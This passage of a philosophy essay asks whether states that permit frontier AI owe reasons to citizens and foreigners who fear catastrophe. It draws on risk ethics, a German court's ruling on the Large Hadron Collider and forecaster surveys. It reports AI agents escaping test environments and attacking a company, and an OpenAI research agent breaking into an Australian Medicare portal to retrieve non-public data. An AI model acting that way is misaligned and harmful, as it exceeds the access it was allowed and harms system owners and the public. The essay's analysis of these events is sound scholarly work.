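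Neither side of the exchange quite addresses the nurse's case. Structural coercion would describe her situation well if her hospital brought in an AI system and she had to use it or lose her job, but it does not describe her fear of extinction. Boettcher understands coercion as a powerful agent's use of enforceable constraints to determine what another agent does, and a chance of dying in a catastrophe does not make the nurse do anything. Her complaint is instead that her government has left her exposed to that risk. Boettcher's argument establishes at most that nobody can assume a legislature's inaction is free of coercion.

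The model could also work against the laboratories. According to *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* (2021), many critics, most notably David Enoch, think its bar for justification is much too high. If hardly any coercive arrangement could meet it, a licensing law would fail, but so might the laws of trespass, contract and trade secrets. If they did, the laboratories would have only a bare liberty to develop AI, like the man with the salad.

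### Governments and omissions

Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) more directly challenged the idea that a state that permits something merely refrains from acting. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, they asked readers to suppose that each execution deters about eighteen murders. If so, they argued, a state without the death penalty cannot excuse itself by saying that the murderers do the killing. The distinction between acts and omissions may make sense for individuals, but they thought it breaks down for governments.

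Sunstein and Vermeule consider three reasons for distinguishing acts from omissions when judging individuals. People who injure others usually have worse characters than people who fail to help. A general duty to help would take over a person's life. And a legal system that tried to assess everybody's omissions would never finish. These reasons lose most of their force for officials. A minister gives up none of her personal liberty when citizens ask her for protection against violence. A government also cannot avoid choosing, because it makes the rules everyone else lives under, and people may do whatever it does not forbid. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a homeowner's air, it has in effect given the factory a right to pollute. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine an absolute monarch who has defined murder, set the limits of self-defence and fixed the prison terms. When her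 subjects start killing each other, she says that she has a natural liberty not to get involved. This would be absurd, because her laws already determine which killings are allowed and how the others are punished.

Carol Steiker, a Harvard law professor, replied in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* with *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (2005). She calls the studies of deterrence highly suspect, but her main objection is moral. She accepts that governments have special duties but denies that this makes a murder the state failed to deter equivalent to an execution, because an execution is a purposeful killing and, in her view, an unjust punishment. Similarly, most people think a police officer must not drive over a person lying in the road, even if that is the only way to reach five drowning people in time, and even though she is on duty and has a special responsibility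 to save lives. For states, as for individuals, inflicting harm seems worse than failing to prevent it.

Steiker is probably right about this, but the point gives a permitting state little defence. It means that a government acts less badly if it lets a laboratory cause a catastrophe than if it causes one on purpose. The nurse has only asked her government for an explanation, though, and a government with special duties to protect people can owe her one even if allowing harm is much less bad than inflicting it. The alternative she has in mind, a licence requirement for AI companies, is also very different from an execution, because the government would not have to kill anybody to protect her. It is plainly regulation, which one of Steiker's section headings contrasts with punishment.

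Sunstein and Vermeule wrote that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions "only begins the analysis". A government that builds a large highway knows that some workers will die, but it may still be right to build it. Similarly, their argument implies that a government that permits frontier AI has made a choice, but it may have chosen well.

### Doing, enabling and allowing

Governments can be more or less involved in what they permit. A person does harm if her own conduct causes it, enables harm if she gives someone else the means to cause it or removes an obstacle to it, and allows harm if she fails to prevent it when she could.

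Clearing an obstacle is a tricky case because it seems to matter whose obstacle it was, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued. Suppose a river is rising and a woman has piled her own sandbags against her neighbour's door. If she changes her mind and takes them home, she stops protecting him, and we would probably say that she let his house flood. If a stranger takes them, it is much more natural to say that the stranger flooded it.

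Suppose the catastrophe claim is true. A state that has never addressed frontier AI still allows the danger. It also protects the laboratories' property, but it protects everyone's, and nobody in government has decided anything about AI.

Licensing is harder to classify because a state that requires licences is stricter than one that doesn't regulate AI, but also more involved in each model it approves, since its officials have examined the model. If an approved drug kills people, the regulator has to explain the approval, whereas a country without a drug regulator has to explain why it never set one up. A state can therefore become more answerable for a particular system by being more careful about AI in general.

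A subsidy goes further and enables development, since the government pays for data centres or research that might not otherwise exist. Governments fund subsidies through taxes, which the nurse has to pay or face a penalty. So even those who accept the asymmetry thesis, and think only coercion needs public justification, should agree that a state that taxes her to speed up frontier AI owes her a justification.

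Overriding local safety laws is the closest of these policies to doing harm. Like the stranger with the sandbags, a national government that strikes down a province's AI law removes protection that other people put in place for themselves. It still does not cause the catastrophe, because the laboratories' own decisions come in between. A defender of the asymmetry thesis might add that the government is only lifting coercion from the companies. But the government is also claiming the authority to overrule the people of the province, and Gaus's own theory requires such claims to be justified.

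### What the United States has done

The American government has done more than stay silent. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring companies that trained the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Three days later he told officials to review what they had done under that order and undo anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. In Hohfeld's terms, he removed a duty from the companies and left them with a liberty to keep their results to themselves. Because the federal government had imposed that duty itself, removing it was like the woman taking her sandbags home, but it was still a decision that anyone could ask him to explain.

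In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than ninety proposed measures. It recommended that federal agencies consider how a state regulates AI before giving it AI-related funding. It also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks. On the same day Trump signed an order to speed up the construction of large data centres. He told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, and told other agencies to shorten environmental reviews and make federal land available. The Energy Department picked four of its sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the government had enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs.

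The administration has also opposed state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and protects employees who warn about such risks. In December Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflict with his policy of light regulation. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and states on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order could not cancel a state law, since only a court or Congress can do that, but Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for some subjects, such as child safety. In September 2026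 the administration was still resisting restrictions, as Kratsios made clear at the Security Council.

The revocation of Biden's order, taken alone, is compatible with the claim that the United States merely permits AI development. But the government's support for data centres goes beyond permission, because it enables development with public land and, where the government provides money, at public expense. The campaign against state laws also goes beyond permission. Californians who worry about catastrophe had persuaded their legislature to act on their concern, and the federal government set out to weaken the power of states to do so. It may have had good reasons, since a company that has to follow fifty different rulebooks has a real problem, and Congress has broad power over commerce between the states. But these are reasons for a policy, so a government that offers them accepts that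 it has a policy to defend.

Japan is a milder case. In May 2025 its parliament passed a law to promote the development and use of AI. The law recognises that people can misuse the technology and lets the government investigate problems and give companies guidance, but it contains no fines and nothing like the American campaign against state laws. Japan does go beyond permission in other ways. Its economy ministry has subsidised computing power for companies that build large models. Since 2019 its copyright law has also let developers train on protected works without asking, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright holders. In Hohfeld's terms, the state took a claim away from authors and gave developers a liberty, which is hard to describe as standing aside.

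### Ladders and kitchen knives

If permitting is something a state does, it may seem that far too many things count as government actions. A government that has not banned ladders has permitted them, even though people die falling off them. It has also permitted countless other things, such as kitchen knives and trampolines, and left many possible licensing schemes unadopted. No government could explain all of this, and a theory that required it to try would be a bad theory.

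Neither Sunstein and Vermeule's argument nor the rest of the nurse's case requires governments to justify publicly every choice they could have made differently, so the objection is not decisive. She can grant that governments owe no account of measures nobody has proposed against dangers nobody has raised. But people with relevant knowledge have told her government that frontier AI could kill her, with arguments that others can examine, and her government has responded with a policy. Nobody has made a comparable case about ladders. If someone did, a short answer would do, because the risks are familiar and most people who climb a ladder have chosen to. A government that has explained why it accepts the risks of frontier development also doesn't have to write a separate defence for each bill it turns down.

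If governments owe explanations only once they have considered a danger, ministers have a reason not to consider it. The obvious remedy is to treat refusing to consider a danger as a decision too. For example, a town council that has never heard about the crack in a school wall has nothing to explain. Once a parent has sent in an engineer's report, the council can repair the wall or conclude that it is safe, but if it files the report unread, it has decided to keep the children in the building.

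The objection succeeds for some countries. If a government has no frontier laboratories on its territory, has spent nothing on AI and has never received a serious request to act, it is only refraining from action. A citizen who fears catastrophe can ask it to explain little except why it has not spoken up abroad.

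## When a disputed risk counts as imposed on others

Suppose the American government concedes that more than coercion needs public justification, and that letting frontier AI development continue is something it has done. It can still tell the nurse in Ohio that she has no complaint, because letting development continue puts her in no danger.

Her complaint was that her government had left her exposed to a chance of dying in a catastrophe. Governments probably should justify exposing people to such a chance. But this government has exposed her to it only if the chance exists, and a state that denies the catastrophe claim thinks it doesn't. The argument that such a state owes her reasons because it has put her at risk is circular, since it assumes that she is right about AI, which is what they disagree about.

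A person's belief that she is in danger is not enough to show that the state has imposed a risk on her. A man may believe that phone masts are killing him, but if they are harmless, a government that licenses them does not put him at risk, however frightened he is. Nor can the state be asked to argue as if a disputed danger were real. It would then be defending itself against a charge it has no reason to accept, and anyone could put it in the same position by alleging a large enough disaster. A campaigner against vaccines could do this, and so could an investor who says that restricting AI will doom humanity to a plague that only AI could have stopped.

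The circularity objection therefore defeats the claim that a permitting state has already wronged the nurse by endangering her. Whether it also defeats the duty to explain depends on why exposing people to risk needs justifying and on what must be true for a risk to exist.

### Harm that never happens

Your friend plays Russian roulette on you while you are asleep. The chamber is empty, and you never find out. Most people think he has wronged you anyway, but philosophers disagree about why. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss several explanations. Aaron James thinks people have an interest in avoiding dangers they cannot control. Rahul Kumar thinks a drunk driver wrongs you because you were entitled to expect him to keep the danger within acceptable limits. John Oberdiek thinks that someone who puts you at risk claims an authority over your life that belongs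 to you, and takes away safe options much as he would by laying traps in your path.

Maheshwari and Nyholm think these explanations all suggest that power matters but don't fully account for it. One of their main examples comes from Chandler, Arizona, where residents in 2018 threw rocks at Google's self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his mother complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. The family was not harmed. But companies had moved their tests from states such as California because Arizona's rules were looser, and no law required anyone to consult residents.

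On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, the family could complain of domination, an idea drawn mainly from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity, even if he never does. A kind slave-owner who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them.

This theory supports the nurse's complaint. Maheshwari and Nyholm use "impunity" partly to mean that powerful people do not have to justify themselves to those they endanger, so a government that has to explain its AI policy would dominate her a little less. Because her complaint is about power, it stands even if no disaster ever happens, as long as one could. A man waving a toy pistol has no power over anyone's life, and if frontier AI cannot hurt anyone, the officials who decide about it have no such power over the nurse.

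### Before and after the outcome

Contractualists have thought harder than most about how to compare one person's risk with another's benefit. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* sets out T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. We must consider each person's objection separately and may not add many small objections together to make a large one. In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones, a technician, is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final, and the only way to help him is to cut the broadcast for ten minutes. On this view, we should help him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much as he would.

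When harm is only possible, contractualists disagree about whether to judge by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by what happens to them in the end (ex post). Suppose a vaccine protects a million children from a dangerous disease but will kill two or three of them. On the ex post view, a child killed by the vaccine has an objection that is very hard to answer. No child has an objection on the ex ante view, because the vaccine makes every child safer, and Johann Frick has pointed out that this view can therefore justify mass vaccination.

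Aaron James describes a dilemma for contractualism in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If the objections of actual victims count, most public policy is hard to justify, since even a road-building programme will kill somebody. If only people's prospects beforehand count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits. Jussi Suikkanen would count both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they have to live under.

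This dispute matters much less than usual when the risk is extinction. Each vaccinated child has a tiny chance of dying, but it is almost certain that some child will die, so the two views start from very different probabilities. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the nurse too, so her chance of dying in one is the same as the chance that anyone does. If that chance is 3%, then on either view her government has to weigh a 3% chance of her death against whatever AI is likely to do for some other individual, such as a child whose disease it might cure.

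If the true probability of catastrophe is zero, there is no risk to weigh. Contractualists can compare risks once they have probabilities for them, but the state that permits frontier AI development disputes the probability of catastrophe.

### Whether everyone would have to stop driving

Another worry is that these theories would forbid too much. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it no longer violates them. If every chance counts, nobody may drive a car or light a barbecue, because either could kill a stranger who never agreed to the risk. The philosopher Sune Holm examines two replies in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016). One is that a risk violates rights only above some threshold. The other is that people may impose risks but owe compensation for them. Holm finds serious practical problems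 with both, and thinks that without an adequate threshold this objection looks fatal to a right against risk. After extinction, compensation would be impossible because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

There is no agreed threshold for how likely an AI catastrophe must be before the risk counts as imposed on others. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that even crossing a street carries a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not object to an AI model that carried a risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup>. He is much less comfortable with one in a million, because the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 8,000, though he is wary of calculations that multiply tiny chances by enormous losses.

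The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his own limit on acceptable risk at 2%, partly because he hopes AI would save humanity from other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every new release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Requiring individual consent does not solve the problem either. As Häggström says, giving every affected person a veto would in effect prohibit large projects, and anything less leaves some people exposed to risks they never accepted. He thinks the companies need collective democratic consent instead.

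Probability may be the wrong thing to measure. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, proposes that puzzles about this right come from a mistaken idea of risk, and distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a careful driver kills someone, something unusual must have happened, such as a brake failure, whereas a death caused by a drunk driver is unsurprising. Many people who fear AI think a catastrophe would be more like the drunk driver's case, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable system will pursue the goals its makers intend.

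In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also thinks that whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its probability and the size of the harm. On his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The nurse accepts the risk from other people driving past her house, they accept the same risk from her, and all of them get to work.

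Hansson's answer to the paralysis objection seems the best one, but it still requires permitting states to give reasons. A driver who passes the nurse's house carefully owes her no special explanation, because she knows the rules of the road and benefits from them. Frontier AI is much less mutual, because she does not run a laboratory and so imposes no comparable risk on OpenAI's shareholders. She may gain enormously from AI, but whether the arrangement works to her advantage depends on how large the danger is and how much of the gain reaches her. A government that relies on Hansson's answer therefore has to tell her why it thinks she will be better off.

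A state that permits frontier AI development should also be able to tell those who fear catastrophe what precautions it expects. *Risks and impositions*, a discussion on an online philosophy forum, quotes a passage in which Scanlon considers a principle that lets risky projects go ahead if people have taken a certain level of care. Someone who is hurt anyway has a reason to reject this principle, but people who would benefit from such projects have a reason to reject a stricter one. A state that defends AI development in this way needs some idea of what level of care it requires.

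### What triggers the duty

The nurse can answer the paralysis objection but not yet the circularity objection. Oberdiek's account of risk helps her answer it partly. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* explains that he defines a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use to estimate it, including objective probabilities where there are any. On this account, your friend put you at risk even though the chamber was empty, because he had no way of knowing that it was. A permitting state must therefore defend itself by arguing that the evidence available now gives a reasonable person no cause for concern, rather than by predicting that AI will turn out to be safe.

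The same article denies that a risk in this sense is itself a harm. That may be right, but a duty to explain does not depend on the nurse having been harmed.

The state may still insist that a reasonable person would see no risk. Someone who fears catastrophe should then argue that her claim is credible enough to need an answer, instead of trying to show that she is in danger. Similarly, if a woman who lives above a wood-burning stove asks the residents' committee whether it is safe, the committee can't refuse to reply on the ground that the stove is safe, because that is what she wants to know. Requiring her to prove the danger first would deny a reply to people who need one because they don't know whether they are in danger.

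This version of the duty isn't circular, because it holds even if the catastrophe claim is false. It is also fairly undemanding, since a government can fulfill it by showing the nurse why she is wrong and does not have to treat AI as dangerous in the meantime. The duty also applies to states that restrict AI development. If doctors make a credible case that a ban on large training runs would delay a cancer treatment, the state owes their patients an explanation.

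The two sides will no doubt disagree about what is credible, but credibility is easier to check than truth. A person who is certain that AI is harmless can still find out who is making the opposite claim, whether they know the subject and how they deal with objections. It is difficult to decide how credible a claim must be. If anyone can meet the standard, governments will spend their time answering people who think phone masts are killing them, but if it requires proof of danger, the two sides will again have to settle whether the risk is real before they can decide whether it counts as imposed.

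### The woman who feared black holes

German judges have had to set a standard like this for a warning about the end of the world. In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the physics laboratory CERN, went to court over its new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists thought the machine might produce microscopic black holes, and she feared that these could destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. Germany is one of the states that support CERN, and she asked the courts to make its government press for limiting the collider's energy to a level older accelerators had already used. A court in Cologne and a higher court rejected her request, as did the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) in February 2010.

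Several principles in the judges' order favour people who fear catastrophe. The state must protect life, and the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which it must act. If a scientific project might have apocalyptic consequences, current science must have practically ruled them out. If such harm is an intelligible possibility, meaning that scientists discuss it or at least cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions and end any contribution it is making to the danger. Officials must also inform themselves as broadly as possible when they make decisions about matters that are not yet understood.

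But the judges denied that anyone can make the state refute every conceivable warning. They said that a person who relies on a warning must first give a coherent account of the danger. A few isolated warnings or a general distrust of physics are not enough. The account must deal with attempts to refute it, at a level of argument that suits the science, and must not contradict what the field already knows. It also can't depend on a chain of causes invented for the occasion that nobody could test independently.

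These conditions apply however large the feared disaster is, since otherwise a person could stop any experiment by tailoring a warning to it. The judges thought that without some such standard, officials could not tell warnings they should look into from irrelevant prophecies. The woman did not meet the standard. In the English wording of *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about".

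This is a sensible place to start looking for the threshold, but the judges were deciding whether a citizen could force her government to act. An explanation is a much smaller demand, so the standard for it should be lower, if anything. The woman had also received one. Physicists had reviewed the collider's safety in 2003, and the LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Bewertung der Sicherheit von Teilchenkollisionen am LHC* updated their review.

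The main argument is easy to follow. Cosmic rays have always struck the atmosphere with more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth is still here. The BVerfG summarised further arguments that any black holes should evaporate at once, and that certain very dense stars could not exist if stable black holes could destroy a planet or a star. Anyone who still disagreed knew exactly which arguments they had to answer.

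The case for fearing AI does considerably better by the judges' standard. Häggström makes three claims: people can build machines far superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, they can do so in the not-too-distant future, and unless they make sure that such a machine's goals match human values, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare. Each claim has published critics and replies, and none of the three contradicts what computer scientists already know. Some of the argument is also testable, and there is evidence for it of a kind that the woman in Zurich lacked. Häggström cites experiments in which AI systems misbehaved badly despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked a company.

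A permitting state could object that the steps from a misbehaving AI system to one that kills everybody are still hypothetical. This objection has some force, since nobody has seen an AI system overpower humanity and no established theory predicts that one will. But superhuman AI has no natural safety record like that of cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth since it formed without causing a catastrophe. Sceptics therefore cannot point to a fact that makes the danger look impossible.

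The judges would probably have given such a government considerable discretion. They thought it was up to the executive to weigh competing scientific opinions, and that it need not follow them all. But the government they deferred to had assessed the risk, and they held that public authorities have a duty to use all available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert analysis. A government that has never done this for AI has no assessment that anyone could defer to.

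Scientific opinion also mattered, and it was very different from opinion about AI. As the judges understood it, most scientists who had studied the black-hole scenario thought its premises were impossible, and even the few who took it seriously claimed only that nobody had refuted it.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters spent several months debating threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. The median AI expert ended by putting the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, ended at 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter saying 12% or more and a quarter saying 0.25% or less.

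The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The tournament's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because they date from before ChatGPT. In a much larger survey in 2023, AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so some must have been very high. The audience at the Harvard event in the paper's title averaged about 50%, which probably reflects who attends such events more than the risk from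 AI.

The newest figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 10% and attributed about two-thirds of the century's total risk of catastrophe to AI.

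The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but members of the public gave it 35%. Science-fiction imagery does not seem to have made the public more pessimistic than the specialists about this, even if it is frightening people, as the head of Hugging Face suggested at the Security Council.

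Official assessments describe a similar division without putting a number on it. About a hundred experts contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and which came out in January 2025. They broadly agreed that the AI systems of that time could not escape human control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought a loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought the chance was modest but worth attention because the harm would be so severe. Governments had asked for this report, and the United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel. It would be strange for governments to commission studies of a danger and then say it was never a serious subject.

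The median specialist in the surveys puts the danger of catastrophe at a few per cent, so science has not practically ruled it out, and the people who warn of it are not a small fringe. The surveys do not show that the catastrophe claim is true.

### Whether the forecasts are worth anything

A permitting state can reply that estimates of the risk are guesses, however many people make them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. One way to support a probability is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing much like extinction by AI has ever happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government.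 That leaves forecasters with their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the tournament's participants, when they explained their figures, mostly speculated as ordinary people do.

It is also very hard to tell whose judgment to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Reliably telling which was better would take about a hundred million forecasts by one common scoring method and about a trillion by another. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The wording of a question can matter enormously too. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about the risk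 of human extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another.

Later evidence supports them about track records. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The experts were both less wrong and more worried, but that is little reason to trust their view of long-term risk, because across all participants, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about that risk.

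Defenders of forecasting can reasonably reply that a probability is at least clearer than a word like "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. They can also point out that governments already have to judge how likely other events with few precedents are, such as the next use of a nuclear weapon, and that changes in a forecast can be informative even if nobody trusts its exact level.

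But the nurse does not need to win this argument, because a claim can be credible without an accurate number. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Most thought it would not, but three looked into it further. Their report, which Häggström quotes, found the danger very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. Häggström sees this as a precedent for today's recklessness, and perhaps it is, but the physicists at least recognised that the question needed an answer before they knew what it was.

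If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government can't justifiably tell the nurse that her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is 5%, or that it is zero. Their argument supports a state that says it doesn't know how large the risk is, but not one that flatly denies there is a risk.

### When the developers agree with her

The black-hole case would have looked very different if the director of CERN had said that the woman in Zurich might be right. Something like this has happened with AI, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects examples. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI has called AI a fundamental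 risk to civilisation. Altman and Amodei said much the same to the Security Council.

There are reasons to discount these company leaders' warnings. A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power to investors, and strict rules might suit large laboratories if smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. The leaders' views are also not typical of informed opinion. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of forecasts by a standing panel fell far short of such leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. That comparison is about the speed of progress more than its danger, but a permitting state could reasonably cite it.

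These are reasons to doubt that the developers are right, and a government could offer them to the nurse as part of its answer, but they hardly show that she is owed no answer. The developers know more about their unreleased models than anyone else does, and trade-secret law helps them keep that knowledge private. Their warnings also have a downside for them, since they give lawmakers who want to license AI an obvious argument. Suppose the man with the wood-burning stove told the residents' committee that it might well burn the building down. The committee could suspect him of boasting about its heat, but it could hardly tell the woman upstairs that her worry was too silly to discuss.

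Flat denial is also awkward for a government that relies on the companies' claims. Governments usually defend frontier development by pointing to what AI will do for medicine, the economy and national defence, and much of this case depends on what developers say about their future systems. A government that believes them about the power of these systems but not about the danger should give its reason. It may have one, because the companies have repeatedly built more capable models, while nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Alternatively, it could stop denying the risk and argue that the benefits are worth it.

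The American government has itself treated some frontier models as unusually sensitive. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials who thought these models too powerful for foreign nationals to use will find it hard to tell people who fear catastrophe that worries about what such systems can do are science fiction. The directive doesn't show that the government fears extinction, though, since it could have been worried only about foreign hackers.

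## Whether reasons are owed to people in other countries

Suppose the nurse in Ohio has a cousin in Adelaide, an Australian who has never lived in the United States. The cousin has heard the same warnings about frontier AI and finds them just as credible. She would die too if AI killed everybody, but she has no vote in the country whose laboratories alarm her. More than nine in ten people alive have no vote there either.

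A credible warning triggers the duty to explain, and a warning that is credible in Ohio is also credible in Adelaide, so this condition does not exclude the cousin. But much of the nurse's case depended on her being American. Boettcher thinks a government owes people public justification because it has involuntary, coercive and final authority over them. Bird bases the duty on the government acting in their name, and Lister bases it on friendship among citizens. None of these describes the American government's relationship to the cousin. She lives under Australian law, and if the American government frightens her, she can ask her own government to complain.

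One of the nurse's arguments does apply unchanged to people in other countries. Maheshwari and Nyholm object to officials holding power over people's lives without having to answer to those people. If American officials have that power over the nurse, they also have it over her cousin abroad, who cannot vote them out.

### The Medicare portal

An American AI system has already caused minor trouble in Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

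OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

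The breach resembles the larger danger in how it reached Australia. No Australian had a say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and the government learned what had happened when the company chose to write. The case can therefore help us work out who must answer to foreigners. In most other respects it is a poor model of a catastrophe. It was minor, nobody disputes that it happened, and the Australians could repair the portal. They could also still use an explanation that came three months late, whereas any explanation of a risk of extinction has to come beforehand. A break-in at a statistics portal also isn't evidence that AI agents could overpower humanity, so we can learn very little from it about how large the risk is.

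OpenAI's agent broke into somebody else's computer, so OpenAI owed the owner a prompt and honest account, wherever the owner lived. This duty comes from ordinary morality and does not depend on public reason, which does not apply to private companies. International law may impose further duties to notify. It is harder to say what the American government owed. Suppose its officials learned of the breach no earlier than Albanese did. Their part in it was letting companies build and test such agents without a licence. Did they owe Australians a reason for that?

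### People who share a state

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known argument that states do not owe reasons to people in other countries. His *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) holds that people owe one another socioeconomic justice as members of the same state. A state forces its laws on its citizens and also treats them as joint authors of those laws, so it must justify to them the inequalities that result. Foreigners are in neither position. In their reply, *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel bluntly summarize his thesis as the claim that there is no justice outside the state.

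Nagel extended the argument to immigration. The United States keeps the cousin out by force, but it does not make its immigration laws in her name or ask her to uphold them. He concluded that "since no acceptance is demanded of them, no justification is required". If a government does not have to give foreigners reasons for laws it enforces against them, it hardly has to give them reasons for leaving its own companies alone. On this view, the American government did not owe Australians reasons for its policy on AI agents.

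In *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, the political theorist Laura Valentini finds it implausible that a state owes reasons only to people in whose name it claims to act. She observes that a highwayman who points a gun at a traveller doesn't claim to act in the traveller's name, but he still has to justify himself. Otherwise, a government could avoid having to give reasons by never claiming to act for the people it harms.

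Even if Nagel is right about immigration, his theory is more compatible with the cousin's demand for reasons than this suggests. His main subject is inequality, and he thinks that duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights hold everywhere. The cousin thinks American policy may get her killed, so her complaint concerns a basic right rather than inequality. Someone could reply that a state must respect foreigners' rights but need not explain how it does so. That would be odd when the danger is in dispute, because her right protects her very little if the officials who may be violating it never have to say why they think they aren't.

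Michael Blake, whose main article on the subject appeared in 2001, is often grouped with Nagel because he also thinks that relative shares of wealth matter only among people who live under the same coercive state. But he has a different reason. He holds that any coercion needs a justification, including coercion of foreigners, and that a state owes its citizens more than outsiders because it does more to them, not because it may care about them more. The American government does not tax or police the cousin, and it does not coerce her by letting AI companies operate. On Blake's theory as it stands, a permitting state therefore owes her nothing. But if justification should match what a state does to people, it is not obvious why only coercion should count, just as it was not obvious in the nurse's case.

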